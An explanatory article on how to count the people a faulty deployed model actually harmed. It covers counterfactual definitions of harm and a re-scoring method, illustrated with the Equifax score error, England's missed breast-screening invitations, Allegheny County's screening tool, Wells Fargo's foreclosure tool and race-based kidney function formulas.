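# Estimating how many people a deployed model actually harmed

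## What is being counted when a model is said to have harmed people?

When an organisation discovers a fault in a model it has deployed, someone has to estimate how many people the fault harmed. A model here is any computational rule that scores, ranks, decides or answers, from a fixed formula for credit risk to a large language model behind a chatbot. The estimate covers realized harm, meaning harm that has already happened, unlike the risk assessments that companies make before a release. Regulators and courts use the estimate to judge how serious an incident was and who should receive compensation.

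Figures for a single incident can differ widely. In the spring of 2022, a coding error caused Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, to send lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. Sources variously put the number of people affected at "a small number," several hundred thousand, or about four million. These figures could all be correct, because "affected" covers several different conditions. Deciding which figure is closest to the number of people harmed requires a definition of harm.

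### Harm as a comparison

A fault harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the baseline, meaning a stated alternative to the faulty model. Which alternative to use is a separate question, but for a coding error the obvious candidate is the same model with the error removed. Under this definition, a fault can harm someone who still ends up better off than before. A borrower may be glad to get a mortgage at 5.25%, but if the correct score would have gotten her 5%, the fault harmed her. An applicant whom the lender would have refused even with the correct score was not harmed by the fault, even if the score was wrong.

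Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Suppose a man applies for a car loan on March 25, 2022. The faulty code gives him a score of 612, the correct code would have given him 634, and the lender refuses anyone below 620. Let Y₁ be what happens to him with the faulty score, and Y₀ what happens to him under the baseline. The fault harmed him if Y₁ is worse than Y₀, and the size of the harm is the difference between them. But only one of these outcomes can happen. The faulty code was running when he applied, so he was refused the loan, which is Y₁. Y₀ never happened, so even better record-keeping could not have captured it. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

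An analyst can nevertheless compute the early part of Y₀. A score is the output of a program, so a bureau that kept the inputs can run the corrected program on them and get the 634, which is called re-scoring. If the lender applies its cut-off mechanically, the analyst can work out the approval as well, but can't compute what follows it. The analyst can learn some of the rest by asking the man, such as whether another lender financed the same car the next morning at the same rate. But the analyst can only infer what he would have done with the approval, including whether he would have signed, usually from the behaviour of similar people who were approved.

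The definition has an awkward consequence when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose that a second bureau, through an unrelated error, had also scored the man below 620, and that the lender would refuse him on either score alone. Removing only one of the errors would not change the refusal, so by the comparison neither error harmed him, though together they plainly did. A baseline with neither error gives the right answer about the pair, but it doesn't show how many people each bureau's own error harmed.

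### The ladder of counts

Several steps separate a faulty line of code from a person who is poorer because of it, and one can count people at each step.

| Count | Who belongs in it | Data it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Everyone whom the faulty model handled during the fault | Logs of past cases and the exact dates of the fault |
| Given a wrong result | Those whose result differs from the corrected model's | Stored inputs and a corrected model |
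| Given a different decision | Those whom a lender or other user of the result treated differently because of it | The user's decision rules and everything else that went into the decision |
| Left with a loss | Those who ended up with a worse rate, no loan or some other cost | What happened to them afterwards, including at other lenders |
| Left with a loss the fault caused | Those who would have escaped that loss under the baseline | Evidence about what would have happened otherwise, often from a comparison group |

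The last two counts are easy to confuse. Suppose the man who was refused a car loan also misses out on a job for which he needed a car. His loss followed a refusal that the fault produced. But if the employer had filled the post before any loan could have come through, he would have missed the job anyway, and the fault did not cause that loss.

Counts generally shrink from one row of the table to the next, but not by a fixed ratio, so nobody can derive the number of losses from the number of wrong results without further data. Different parties hold those data. A credit bureau can count the people exposed and the wrong results from its own records, but the lenders have the records of decisions, and only the borrowers know a good part of what happened afterward. A bureau that publishes nothing below the second row may therefore be reporting everything it knows.

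### Equifax's error, from the top of the ladder down

The error began on March 17, 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that computed scores for lenders. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, Equifax had introduced test code into the live system, and some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one. Inputs that depend on dates, such as whether somebody had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, were therefore wrong for some consumers, and scoring formulas such as FICO's used those wrong inputs. Equifax also sold some of these inputs, known as attributes, to third parties that calculate their own scores, so an error in an attribute could distort a lending decision even when Equifax had supplied no score.

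The exposed are all the people the server scored before the repair. Neither the order nor Equifax's 2022 statements give their number. Equifax originally said the error ended on April 6, but the CFPB gave April 8. The two extra days lengthen a three-week window by about a tenth, and presumably increase the number of people exposed by a similar share.

The available figures for wrong results use different units. In an alert, Freddie Mac, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, reportedly warned that about 12% of scores might be wrong. Two senators and a congressman cited the same share from the trade press in a letter to Equifax's chief executive, published by Senator Warren's office (2022). They also cited *Wall Street Journal* reports that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points, and that a large auto lender had learned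 of several thousand applicants whose scores moved by 25 points or more. The 12% is a share of scores, and one person shopping for a mortgage may generate several, whereas the 18% is a share of the people who applied to one bank.

In a statement of August 2, Equifax (2022) said that "less than 300,000" consumers had a score shift of 25 points or more and that "the majority of scores" did not shift. *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022) quoted the company that day as writing "the vast majority". Either wording is consistent with 12% of scores being wrong, and neither helps much in estimating how many people had a wrong score.

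The figure of four million comes from the lawsuit that consumers brought over the error. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, covers every individual for whom Equifax reported to a third party a score or attribute that "differed from what it would have been" without the error. This definition compares what Equifax reported with an error-free baseline, but does not mention decisions or losses. To find the differences, the parties rely on a 2022 Equifax analysis that compared the affected scores and attributes with simulated corrected ones. Class counsel put the class at around four million people, Manins (2026) reported in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*. The broad class fits the legal claim. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class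 settlement* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures to assure the accuracy of what it reported. Such a failure is complete once Equifax reports the wrong number, whatever the lender then does with it.

The four million and the 300,000 both count wrong results, but the larger count includes any result with a one-point shift or a changed attribute, while the smaller starts at shifts of 25 points. Drawing on Equifax's own analysis, the CFPB reported that over 600,000 consumers had scores at least 10 points too low and 139,000 had scores at least 25 points too low. When it announced its order, the CFPB referred to inaccurate scores for "several hundred thousand consumers", which fits the larger drops and leaves out everyone whose score was wrong by less. The number of people exposed is missing, but the 12% and the four million allow a rough guess.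 If the 12% share of scores also held for people, four million wrong results would imply about 33 million people exposed. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, so this estimate is reliable to an order of magnitude at best.

Scores moved in both directions. Equifax reported "shifts" of 25 points or more for "less than 300,000" people, while the CFPB reported 139,000 decreases. If both figures come from the same analysis, as many as 160,000 people could have had scores at least 25 points too high. This is an inference, and the true number may be much smaller because Equifax gave only an upper limit. Errors in both directions are plausible, though, because a program using the wrong reference date may treat an old account as younger than it is, which tends to lower a score, or overlook a recent credit application, which tends to raise it. Some people with raised scores will have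 got loans or rates that the correct score would have denied them, so the error left them better off, at least at first. They are still members of the settlement class. Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), from one of the law firms for the class, describes the suit as being about lowered scores for approximately four million Americans, but the class definition in the agreement does not support that description.

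### From scores to decisions and losses

The public record on decisions is much thinner. On August 4, Equifax (2022) wrote that, based on an initial analysis, "only a small number" of the consumers with a score shift may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that "thousands" may have been offered less favourable terms. The two statements are compatible, since 4,000 people would be 0.1% of the class, but both are hedged and neither gives a count.

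The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its effect. At a lender with a cut-off of 620, a fall from 621 to 619 turns an approval into a refusal, while a fall from 790 to 750 may change nothing. Some lenders look at more than one bureau. If a mortgage lender takes the middle of three scores, and an applicant has 700 and 690 from the other bureaus, then an Equifax score of 660 instead of 695 lowers the middle score by only 5 points. Lenders also weigh debt, savings and employment, as Equifax pointed out. The 139,000 large drops therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of worse decisions, because many of those people will have got the same decision anyway and some people with small drops will have got a worse one. Finding the number would require putting the corrected scores through each lender's own rules. Equifax could not do that alone, and it said in its August 2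 statement that it was collaborating with its customers "to determine the actual impact to consumers".

Counting losses takes a further step beyond counting changed decisions. According to the letter from Congress, Equifax reportedly began to alert lenders only in May 2022, and some lenders were then trying to reprice loans or let rejected applicants apply again. Where that worked, the wrong score had changed the lender's decision but perhaps caused little or no lasting loss. But interest rates were rising that year, so a person refused in March and approved in June could well have paid a higher rate than the correct score would have secured in March. In the letter, members of Congress asked Equifax for nearly every count on the ladder separately: how many scores were wrong, how many of these led to a rejection, how many led to a higher rate, and how many consumers turned down a loan because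 of the higher rate. A list of overpriced loans would not include the last group.

### The order and the settlement

The CFPB issued its order on January 17, 2025, and Equifax consented to it without admitting or denying the findings about the error. The $15 million fine also covered Equifax's failures in handling consumers' disputes about their credit reports. As WTOP's *Equifax ordered to pay $15 million* (2025) reported, the order included no compensation for consumers.

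The $100 million settlement would pay them, but the court has given it only preliminary approval, on August 17, 2026. *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement* (Levine, 2026) lists November 27 as the last day to opt out or object, December 28 as the last day to claim, and January 22, 2027 as the final hearing. *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (Hurley, 2026) reported on November 30 that four weeks remained for claims. Equifax denies that it broke the law. Class members can't be paid until the court gives final approval and any appeals are over.

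Everyone who files a valid claim will get an equal share, which the plaintiffs estimate at $95 to $280. If the court grants the lawyers the full third of the fund they intend to request, plus $500,000 in expenses, and administration costs $1.5 million, about $64.7 million remains. Payments in that range would go to between 230,000 and 680,000 people, or roughly 6% to 17% of the class. If all four million claimed, each would get about $16. The number of people paid will depend mostly on who reads and answers a notice. It will be no better a measure of harm than the size of the class, because the claim form asks for no evidence of a refused loan or a higher rate. Claimants sign a printed statement that includes the words "I believe that I was harmed and wish to recover."

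### How many people, and how much each

Even a perfect count of the people the error harmed would not measure how badly it harmed them. Total loss is the number of people harmed multiplied by their average loss, and either factor can change without the other. A borrower who pays 5.25% instead of 5% on a $300,000 thirty-year mortgage pays about $46 more a month, or about $16,600 more if she keeps the loan for the full term. Someone who pays one percentage point too much on a $500 card balance loses $5 a year. Four such borrowers lose more over thirty years than ten thousand such cardholders lose in one year, although the cardholders would make up nearly all of the people counted.

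A word like "small" obscures the distinction. In June 2022 Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, told investors that the impact would be "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax". The company later explained that he had meant its own finances. An impact can be small in that sense while a few borrowers bear large losses, or while very many people bear slight ones. In their letter, the lawmakers raised the amount of each loss separately, asking whether Equifax would compensate people for a higher rate over the whole life of a loan. It will not do so under the settlement, which would pay the borrower with the more expensive mortgage the same amount as a claimant who lost $5 on a card.

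## Which alternative should the model be compared with?

In the Equifax case, the natural baseline was the same scoring formulas with the correct date. For other faults, there can be more than one reasonable baseline. Suppose a lender replaces its loan officers with a model, which refuses 3,000 people in its first month. The lender then discovers that the model misread some applicants' incomes and used postcodes, which the law forbids in this example. How many of the 3,000 the model harmed depends on what would have happened to them under the alternative, and there are at least four alternatives to consider. The counts below are invented.

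| Baseline | What it means here | Refused applicants who would have got a loan |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected model | The same model, reading incomes properly | 400 |
| The earlier process | The loan officers | 900 |
| No automated decision | No model, and nobody in its place | 0 |
| The rule that law or policy required | A model that reads incomes properly and ignores postcodes | 650 |

The corrected model isolates the effect of the coding error and is usually the easiest baseline to compute, but it still uses postcodes, so people refused a loan because of their postcode don't count as harmed. A comparison with the loan officers measures the effect of deploying the model. But the officers also made mistakes, and their records are rarely good enough to show how they would have treated a new applicant. If the baseline is no decision at all, nobody gets a loan, so no refusal counts as a harm.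 With the same baseline, a model that stops benefit payments to suspected fraudsters harms everyone it flags, because they would all have kept their money. The legal baseline measures how many people did not get what they were owed, but somebody first has to establish what the rule was, which can be difficult.

### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, write the baseline into the definition of harm. The analyst names a default action, and harm is the well-being that a person would have had under the default action and does not have now. With Y₁ and Y₀ as before, and the default action as the baseline, the harm to one person is

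h = Σ P(Y₀ = y) × max(0, U(y) − U(Y₁))

The sum runs over every outcome y that the default action might have produced. P(Y₀ = y) is the probability of that outcome given everything known about the person, including how things turned out, and U measures how well off an outcome leaves them. If a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, and a refused man had an 80% chance of approval under the default, the harm to him is 0.8. Adding these figures for everyone exposed gives the expected number of people harmed. Because of the "max", a person the model made better off adds zero to the total instead of cancelling someone else's loss, so the total is gross harm.

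Because the default is an input, the same conduct can count as harmful or harmless. In one of their examples, a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. The default is the treatment, and the formula gives a positive harm. In another, a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The default is no treatment, which is what happened, so the harm is zero.

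Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if the outcome leaves the person below the default level and the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused that outcome rather than a better one. For what they call strict harm, the alternative must also not have led to anything worse. Their example is a diner who decides not to tip. The diner harms an American waiter, who can count on a tip, because the default level includes one. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner only fails to benefit the waiter.

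Beckers and colleagues also use a wider sense of "caused" than a comparison of Y₁ with Y₀. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by the simple comparison it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the analyst to hold some facts fixed while changing others. The cannonball killed nobody, since Batman was already dead. If the analyst keeps that fact and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

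Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that nothing is harmful compared with itself, and that an analyst who wants to know what the drug did should take no treatment as the default. Likewise, if a law requires a harmful model and the analyst uses that legal rule as the baseline, the model will be counted as harming nobody, however much damage it does. This result follows from the choice of baseline, so it isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

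### People who would have lost anyway

Suppose a woman is in the same position as the man who wanted a car loan. The faulty model scores her 612 instead of 634, below the cut-off of 620. Her lender also refuses anyone who spends more than 45% of their income on debts, and she spends 52%. Neither the debt rule nor the data behind it is faulty.

Suppose the lender checks the score first and stops at the first failure, so nobody looked at her debts. With the correct score as the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero, because she would have passed the first check and failed the second. They also offer a path-specific version, in which the analyst can block chosen routes from the action to the outcome. If the analyst blocks the route from the score to the debt check, the debt check still doesn't happen, and the correct score gets her the loan. So their approach can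 give either answer, depending on which routes the analyst blocks.

Beckers and colleagues use a similar step in their definition of a cause. That definition holds fixed the fact that her debts did not produce the refusal, so the faulty score counts as a cause. Whether the score harmed her then depends on the default level. It did if the default is having the loan, but not if the default is what the lender's valid rules would have given her, because she is no worse off than that.

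The answer changes again if the lender runs both checks on every applicant. She then fails the debt check too, so correcting the score while holding that failure fixed no longer gets her the loan. On the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the two failures together cause the refusal, but the faulty score alone does not. Only the way the lender runs its checks has changed, while her file and her result are the same as before. A count of harmed people should not depend on that change. For counting, this favours the simple comparison, or a default level that follows the lender's valid rules.

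Richens and colleagues use their own example to argue against holding facts fixed. An officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. If the analyst holds fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death, even though no rescue could have succeeded. The debt check is like the second sharpshooter because it had no effect only because something else took effect first.

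The fault may still have wronged the applicant, who was entitled to a decision based on accurate facts. If the lender told her that her score was too low, she may spend a year repairing a score that was fine while her debts grow. Leaving people like her out of the count also makes the same fault look smaller at a strict lender than at a lenient one, although the model performed equally badly at both. And an organisation can easily claim later that it would have refused someone on other grounds that it never examined at the time.

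However, the fault did not lose her a loan. Paying her for one would leave her better off than if the model had worked, and if the compensation fund is fixed, the money would come from people who did lose a loan. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that students suspended without a proper hearing could recover nominal damages, of no more than one dollar, even if a hearing would have ended in the same suspension. The applicant likewise belongs in a count of people wronged but not in a count of people harmed, provided that the lender really was applying the debt rule to everyone at the time. The class in the Equifax settlement is a count of people wronged.

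### England's missing screening invitations

On May 2, 2018, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. He blamed a computer algorithm. Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that about 5,000 women had missed an invitation they should have had. Better data explain part of the difference, but the final drop, from about 122,000 to about 5,000, came from comparing the women's records with a different rule.

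Screening units in England invite women in batches, usually one GP practice at a time, as mobile scanners come round about every three years. Most units select women by year of birth, not by exact age. A woman should get her first invitation in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52, depending on when the scanner reaches her area, and her seventh and last in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. About one woman in six is still 67 at her last screening. The programme had worked roughly this way since the late 1980s, though the upper age limit was lower at first. The Review could find no document defining "70".

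In November 2013 a new service specification, the document that sets out what screening units must deliver, stated instead that women should get an invitation within 36 months of their previous screening, "until they reach the age of 71". A woman last screened at 67 would therefore be due another screening at 70. The Review found no ministerial decision, consultation or software change to accompany this wording, and none of the organisations involved could explain who had signed off the document. Units kept sending letters that told women not to expect an automatic invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years. The Review concluded that the drafters had made a mistake.

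Public Health England (PHE), the agency that supported the programme, found the mismatch around the turn of 2018 while checking data connected with AgeX, a trial of extending screening to women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73. PHE noticed that the algorithm that randomly assigned women to the trial was leaving out those who had not yet turned 71. On internal legal advice, PHE treated the specification as the standard and concluded that the software had failed. But the algorithm sorted women by year of birth, like the rest of the programme, and the trial team told PHE so. The Review found no systemic IT error because the software did what its designers intended. It conflicted with a sentence in the specification that was written years later.

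Four real failures together explain the roughly 5,000 invitations missed over nine years. If a batch ran across the new year and staff entered the later date, the algorithm could treat a woman of 69 as too old. Staff also had to type the details of each batch into two separate systems, and sometimes got them wrong. Women who moved to another practice could drop out of the cycle. In units that had fallen behind schedule, some women passed the age limit before their turn came.

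PHE also applied the specification to the years before it existed. It counted from 2009, although the document dates from November 2013 and came out in 2014. PHE wrote to roughly 196,000 women, but later decided that 74,000 of them should not have been included even by its own criteria. Of the remaining 122,000, the Review found that about 117,000 had received their last invitation on schedule, in the year they turned 68. With November 2013 as the cut-off, some 55,000 of those 117,000 would have been due another invitation before the specification was written. So even under the specification, only about 67,000 women had missed an invitation.

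5,000 is a better estimate than 67,000 of how many women the programme let down. Whether withholding an eighth invitation harms a woman or merely fails to benefit her depends on what she could count on, and almost nobody had told women to count on an eighth. There is still a respectable case for the larger figure. The specification was public, it formed part of the annual agreement between the health department and NHS England, and the Review criticised NHS England for not holding units to it. The Review allowed that the specification might have created a reasonable expectation, but thought women were more likely to have relied on the letters they received.

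Others used a different cutoff. In May 2018, Queen Mary University of London's *The breast screening scandal part 1 why did it happen* argued that government policy had been to screen women aged 50 to 70, that some areas had stopped at the 70th birthday, and that women deserved an apology for this. Radiology Business reported that Peter Sasieni, a screening researcher at King's College London, thought the true number might be nearer 500,000 because he dated the problem to 2005, when the programme was extended to women up to 70.

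Re-scoring the old batches would not have resolved the dispute over the age limit. In September 2018 PHE changed the trial software to use exact dates of birth. An analyst who ran the old batches through this "corrected" version would presumably find most of the 117,000 women again, because the new code has the disputed limit built in.

### From missed invitations to shortened lives

Hunt also said that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened, a range that came from PHE's modelling. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, got a similar answer from a short calculation, which Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, reported in the *BMJ*. The programme claimed to prevent one early death for every 1,400 women screened, and about 70% of the women would have attended if invited:

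450,000 / 1,400 × 0.7 = 225

On June 4 Hunt lowered the estimates to 174,000 women who had missed an invitation, 130,000 of them still alive, and "fewer than 75" shortened lives, according to Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* (2018). Reducing the original range in proportion to the number of women would give 52 to 104, so PHE presumably changed some other assumption too. The table applies Spiegelhalter's arithmetic to each count.

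| Women counted | Number | Shortened lives by the same arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Specification applied from 2009, highest possible count | 450,000 | 225 |
| The same, with better data | 174,000 | 87 |
| The same, living women only, after PHE's corrections | 122,000 | 61 |
| Specification applied from November 2013 | 67,000 | 34 |
| Rule actually in force | 5,000 | 2.5 |

The figure of 2.5 is only an illustration. The 1 in 1,400 is in doubt, and the 5,000 come from a list of women PHE wrote to in 2018. That list presumably left out women who had already died, who matter most to a count of shortened lives.

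In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that approximately 450,000 women missed breast cancer screening*, Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist at Cambridge, described such estimates as little more than hand waving. He argued that there was little good evidence that screening benefits older women, and none on the effect of a single extra screen after twenty years of screening. The 1 in 1,400 appears to be an average over the whole programme. The Review cites a 2012 panel's estimate that screening prevents one death for every 235 women invited over twenty years, which at seven invitations each is one death per 1,645 invitations. But these women had missed only the last screen in a series, which may prevent many more or many fewer deaths than the average screen. In the same collection, Nora Pashayan, of University College London, compared regular screening until 70 with regular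 screening until 67. Screening until 70 led to more diagnoses of breast cancer by the age of 85, but no important fall in deaths.

Those extra diagnoses matter because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms. Pharoah cited the 2012 panel's estimate of three such overdiagnosed cancers for every death prevented. If 270 women had lost years of life, then by Spiegelhalter's estimate up to 800 others had avoided unnecessary treatment. But a woman who should have been invited and was not was also denied a choice, as Hiom (2018) argued for Cancer Research UK in *Breast screening error*, which also criticised the range of 135 to 270 as misleading. The lost choice is a reason to count her as wronged even if missing the screen did her no harm, or did her good.

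The AgeX trial should eventually replace some of the guesswork, since it measures the effect of one extra screening visit, including at ages just above those in dispute. The University of Oxford expects to publish the first mortality results in 2027–28 and the final ones in 2032–33. According to the university's trial protocol, nobody will know how large the effect of a single extra visit is until the final results are in.

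## How are past cases re-scored with a corrected model?

Re-scoring past cases with the corrected model as the baseline can identify the people a fault affected as well as count them, but only if someone kept the data.

### The procedure

A full re-scoring takes seven steps.

1. Fix the fault period. The analyst establishes when the faulty code handled its first real case and when it handled its last. If a repair left part of the fault in place, or the same code ran in another product, a period that looks exact can leave out whole groups of people.
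2. Recover the inputs as they stood on the day of each decision. A credit file pulled today contains debts and payments from later months, which the lender could not have known about.
3. Reproduce the old results. The analyst runs the faulty model on the recovered inputs and compares its output with the logged results. A match suggests that the inputs are complete and that the analyst has understood the fault. After a mismatch, some of the differences found later may come from altered data.
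4. Run the corrected model on the same inputs. If the output is partly random, as it is with most chatbots, one run per case is not enough, and the analyst has to compare how often each version gives a bad answer.
5. Apply the decision rule of the time, including any other checks the person had to pass.
6. Allow for human override. Where staff could depart from the model, the analyst needs to know what they decided, and what they would have decided with the correct result.
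7. Trace later losses, such as a dearer loan or a foreclosure, and ask which of them a correct decision would have prevented.

The first five steps are mostly computing, and the last two add most of the uncertainty.

### An invented example

Suppose a lender's faulty model handled 100,000 applicants and refused 30,000 of them. The corrected model refuses 26,000. Re-scoring each case gives this table.

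| | Corrected model approves | Corrected model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model approved | 67,000 | 3,000 | 70,000 |
| Faulty model refused | 7,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 74,000 | 26,000 | 100,000 |

The model wrongly refused 7,000 people and approved 3,000 whom the corrected model would have refused. An analyst who had only the totals would see 4,000 extra refusals, because the 3,000 approvals offset 3,000 of the refusals in the totals without helping any of the people wrongly refused.

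Suppose next that staff reviewed the refusals and reversed 20% of the 7,000 wrongful ones. Then 1,400 people got their loans, and 5,600 wrongful refusals remain. If the lender logged its final decisions, the analyst can look up how many were reversed. If it kept only the model's output, the analyst has to estimate the reversal rate for wrongful refusals specifically. Staff who reverse 5% of all refusals may reverse a much larger share of the wrongful ones, because those files look too good to refuse. Using 5% here would leave 6,650 people in the count instead of 5,600.

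Staff never saw the corrected results, so the logs can't show what they would have done with them. If they would have turned down 5% of the 5,600 anyway, perhaps over a suspicious payslip, 5,320 remain. Suppose the lender then follows up with these people and finds that 3,000 borrowed elsewhere within days on equal terms and 400 had dropped the purchase for other reasons. That leaves 1,920 people with a loss. Someone could honestly report 7,000, 5,600 or 1,920 for this fault, depending on which step they stopped at.

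### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests how much difference human override can make. Hotline workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records, such as those on past welfare contacts and criminal justice, to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

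The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw up to December 2017 with recalculated ones. Most were equal or close. Workers often investigated cases whose displayed score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases with a higher recalculated score and around 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed.

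The workers seem to have been right to do so, because more than half of the families they investigated in that band whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Errors in the other direction had more effect. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. The wrong label didn't cause all of these investigations, because workers would have investigated some of the families anyway. The county investigated about 45% of all the cases in the study. If workers would have investigated these families at the same rate without the label, which is only a guess, the wrong label changed the decision for 12 families in 100. A count of wrong labels would then overstate the number of changed decisions about eightfold.

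De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, where the correct data were still available. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. The study could not test these explanations, but if they are right, we can infer little from Allegheny County's override rate about how a loan officer who sees only a score would behave.

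The re-scoring was also imperfect. The researchers could not reproduce the glitch, so they could not determine what the faulty tool would have shown for cases from before its launch. Some inputs had also changed for ordinary reasons by the time of the recalculation. For example, a different person might have been recorded as the perpetrator. Some scores that look wrong may therefore have been correct at the time, although the researchers doubted that such changes affected the scores much.

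### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used a software tool to decide whether borrowers facing foreclosure qualified for a repayment plan or a loan modification, which eases the terms of a loan. Reints (2018) reported in *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures* that the tool overestimated attorneys' fees and the bank turned away borrowers who should have qualified.

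In August 2018 the bank put the number of wrongful denials at 625 and said about 400 of these borrowers had lost their homes. The count covered accounts in foreclosure between April 13, 2010 and October 2, 2015, when the bank corrected the error. A wider review of the tool then found a related error. According to WFAE's *Miscalculation By Wells Fargo Costs Customers Their Homes*, the newly found accounts had been in foreclosure between March 15, 2010 and April 30, 2018. In November the bank raised its figures to 870 denials and 545 foreclosures.

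The first count was too low by more than a quarter because the bank had based the fault period on one error when there were two, though the count may have been accurate for the error it covered. The bank said at the time that it might find more. In December 2022 the CFPB, in a much broader order against Wells Fargo, found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of mortgage modifications, some of which ended in wrongful foreclosures. That total may include denials caused by errors other than the fee calculation.

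The bank disputed that the denials had caused the foreclosures. It was still responsible for the denials, but its objection affects the count. All these borrowers were already in the foreclosure process, and some would have lost their homes even with easier terms. Reints calls all 545 foreclosures mistaken, which assumes that every borrower would have kept the house. We can illustrate the difference with two made-up percentages. If 30% of the 870 borrowers would have lost their homes anyway, that accounts for 261 foreclosures, and the denials caused the other 284. At 50%, the denials caused 110. A better percentage could come from similar borrowers whom the bank approved, if it published how many of them kept their homes.

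The bank had set aside $8 million for compensation in August, or $12,800 for each of the 625 people. Spread over 870 people, the same sum comes to about $9,200 each. When the bank announced the higher count, it had not said whether it would add money.

### Recalculating time on the kidney waiting list

The largest re-scoring among these cases began in January 2023, when US hospitals started to recalculate the waiting time credited to Black patients on the kidney transplant list. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A formula converts the creatinine level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is above 90 in a healthy younger adult. Patients on the list start to collect waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, and those with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner.

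For decades, the common formulas for estimating kidney function included a race term. One multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 and another by 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. Black patients therefore appeared to have better kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result, and took longer to fall to 20, the level at which they could start accruing waiting time for a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned such formulas for its purposes in July 2022. From January 5, 2023, it also required every kidney programme to search its list for Black candidates who had lost waiting time because of the race term, and to request credit for that time. Candidates did not have to apply. Each programme had until January 3, 2024 to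 review its list, tell its patients about the policy and submit the credit requests.

Under *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), a candidate qualifies for an earlier waiting-time start date if the records contain an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. A patient whose result drops from 22 to 19 qualifies, but one whose result drops from 14 to 11 does not, because both values are below 20. The OPTN moves the start of a qualifying candidate's waiting time back to the date of the blood test that met the criterion.

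This test is narrower than it looks. Let E be the eGFR without the race term and c the multiplier. The candidate qualifies if

E ≤ 20 < c × E

so E must lie between 20/c and 20. With a multiplier of 1.159 that means between about 17.3 and 20, and with 1.210 between about 16.5 and 20. The patient needs a blood test from the time when their kidney function was passing through this band. Someone who went from 25 to 12 between two tests has nothing to submit, even if the race term cost them a year.

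The bands are approximate because they assume the rest of the formula stays the same. The OPTN let programmes use any formula without a race term, so there was no single corrected model. Two hospitals could therefore get different results from the same blood test.

Normally, a patient who qualifies by eGFR collects no waiting time before joining the list, but the credits can start years before the patient registered. In effect, the OPTN also assumes that without the race term, a doctor would have referred the patient and a hospital would have listed them on the day of the qualifying test. This can overstate the time lost because of the race term, since many patients of every race are referred late, as some members of the OPTN's committees objected. The credit can also understate the loss, because the oldest qualifying test on file may come well after the patient's kidney function fell to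 20. The committees considered giving everyone the same credit but rejected this because people had lost very different amounts of time.

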